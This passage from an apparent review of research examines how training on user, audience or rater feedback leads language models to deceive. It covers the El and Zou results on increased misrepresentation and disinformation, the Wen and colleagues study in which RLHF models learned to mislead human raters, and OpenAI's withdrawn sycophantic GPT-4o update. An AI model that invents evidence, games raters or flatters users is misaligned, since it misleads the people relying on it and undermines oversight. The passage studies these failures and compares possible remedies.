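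El and Zou trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the message that the majority chose and discards the other. Text feedback adds a second task, predicting the audience's comments. Neither method is DPO, though the chosen and rejected messages would make a natural preference pair, and El and Zou suggest trying DPO in future work. Each message also stands alone rather than being part of a conversation.

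The table shows the results of text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version minus 50 percentage points. The other figures are the percentages of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

| Task and harm | Qwen: gain | Qwen: flagged | Llama: gain | Llama: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% | 5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
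| Elections: disinformation | 3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% | 4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 3.04 | 26.69% → 29.87% | 4.87 | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% | 2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 7.51 | 1.60% → 1.86% | 2.43 | 0.98% → 1.37% |

In nine of the ten cases, the trained model produced more of the harm. One pitch called a watch case silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing raised the death toll from "at least 78" to 80.

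The abstract's figures make the effect look larger and neater than it is. The abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more pitches across 1,024 products. The election figures combine two different models. The social media figures do belong together, and they show that the share of Qwen's posts with disinformation nearly tripled.

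Harmful behavior also didn't closely track the gains in performance. Qwen became barely more persuasive in sales but misrepresented products more often, while Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, the gains remained. Averaged over models and methods, populist rhetoric rose by 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0% relative to their starting rates, while election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. The evidence is therefore better for an increase in exaggeration and populism than for an increase in disinformation.

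El and Zou also tested the Llama sales model on people. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), participants said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy than the untrained model's would. The gain therefore carried over from simulated customers to real people. But the participants judged only how appealing the descriptions were, and El and Zou suggest that real users who know more might penalise invented details.

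### Misleading human raters

The best evidence from human studies comes from questions with known answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method that uses a reward model. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked.

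For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on ratings of arguments about such passages and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' replies. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved | Raters' error rate |
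|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, raters choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. They earned more for correct decisions and used the full three minutes before and after training, so lack of effort doesn't explain the change.

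The trained question-answering model cherry-picked or invented evidence more convincingly and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its incorrect code passed the raters' own tests more often. Nobody had trained either model to mislead. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, their wrong answers misled people far less often and their accuracy improved. Because the training was otherwise similar, this comparison is the strongest evidence that the reward caused the misleading behavior.

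The test used single answers, and three minutes is not long for a passage of several thousand words. But the test probably understates the danger in conversation in one respect. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. In a conversation, the other person reveals which tricks might work on them.

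### A withdrawn update to ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

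The warning signs resemble those in the simulations. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user results.

The GPT‑4o update wasn't a controlled experiment. Several things changed at once, including how ChatGPT used memory, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The flattery and validation OpenAI described are also milder than the lies and targeting in Williams and colleagues' study. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 2% of them gave gameable feedback, that would be 10 million people.

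### Why social-goal training looks safer

The SOTOPIA experiments seem to contradict this. SDPO raised relationship scores along with goal scores, which its developers took as a sign that their agents weren't using threats or deception. Yu and colleagues concluded that SOTOPIA-RL's gains didn't come from reward hacking. Hwang and colleagues' ToMA agent helped a stronger partner, somewhat to its own disadvantage.

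But the relationship score can miss harm that the partner welcomes, as the delighted user did in therapy talk. A judge rating the pharmacist's conversation for closeness and goodwill might score it highly. SOTOPIA's scenarios are mostly cooperative, so an agent can gain without harming its partner, but in the booking environment the honest reply always disappointed the customer.

It matters which consequences the score includes.

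| Training | Partner's interest | Truth | Later regret | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ratings (Williams and colleagues) | Only immediate satisfaction | Not scored | Not scored | Lies, steering and harmful encouragement |
| Audience's choice (El and Zou) | Only which message people prefer | In the instructions, not the score | Not scored | More of most harms, in small amounts |
| Raters' approval (Wen and colleagues) | Only approval | Only as far as raters notice errors | Not scored | More wrong answers approved |
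| Correctness (Wen and colleagues) | Not scored | Scored | Not scored | People misled far less often |
| SDPO | Relationship score | Not scored | Not scored | Better relationships, lies not counted |
| ToMA | Partner's goal counts as much as the agent's | Not scored | Not scored | Partner's goal score can rise |

Something can satisfy a person without being in their interest, and the first row shows the effect of scoring only satisfaction. Counting the partner's goal, as ToMA does, is better if the goal is something the partner would still want on reflection. It wouldn't help the pharmacist, whose stated goal is permission to steal.

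Scoring replies for truth removes much of the problem when the facts are known, as Wen and colleagues' comparison shows. It doesn't catch true statements that mislead, and it can't settle questions without a factual answer, such as whether someone should go camping. In political persuasion, choosing replies for their effect on beliefs without scoring accuracy made a model's claims slightly less accurate.

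None of the training scores in the table includes later regret. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A delayed rating could reverse a preference pair. Suppose the customer rates the false booking claim 9 out of 10 on the spot and the honest report of an error 4. At the airport, the same customer might rate the lie 1 and the honest report 7. DPO would then train the model to prefer the honest report instead of the lie.

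Simulations could collect such ratings cheaply by showing the simulated partner the hidden facts before it scores the conversation, though a model's guess about regret may differ from a person's. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking real users whether they approve of a change in themselves after it has happened. That works well for a missing ticket, because the user will learn the facts whatever the assistant said, but less well for a changed opinion, because a person the model has persuaded will usually approve of their new view.
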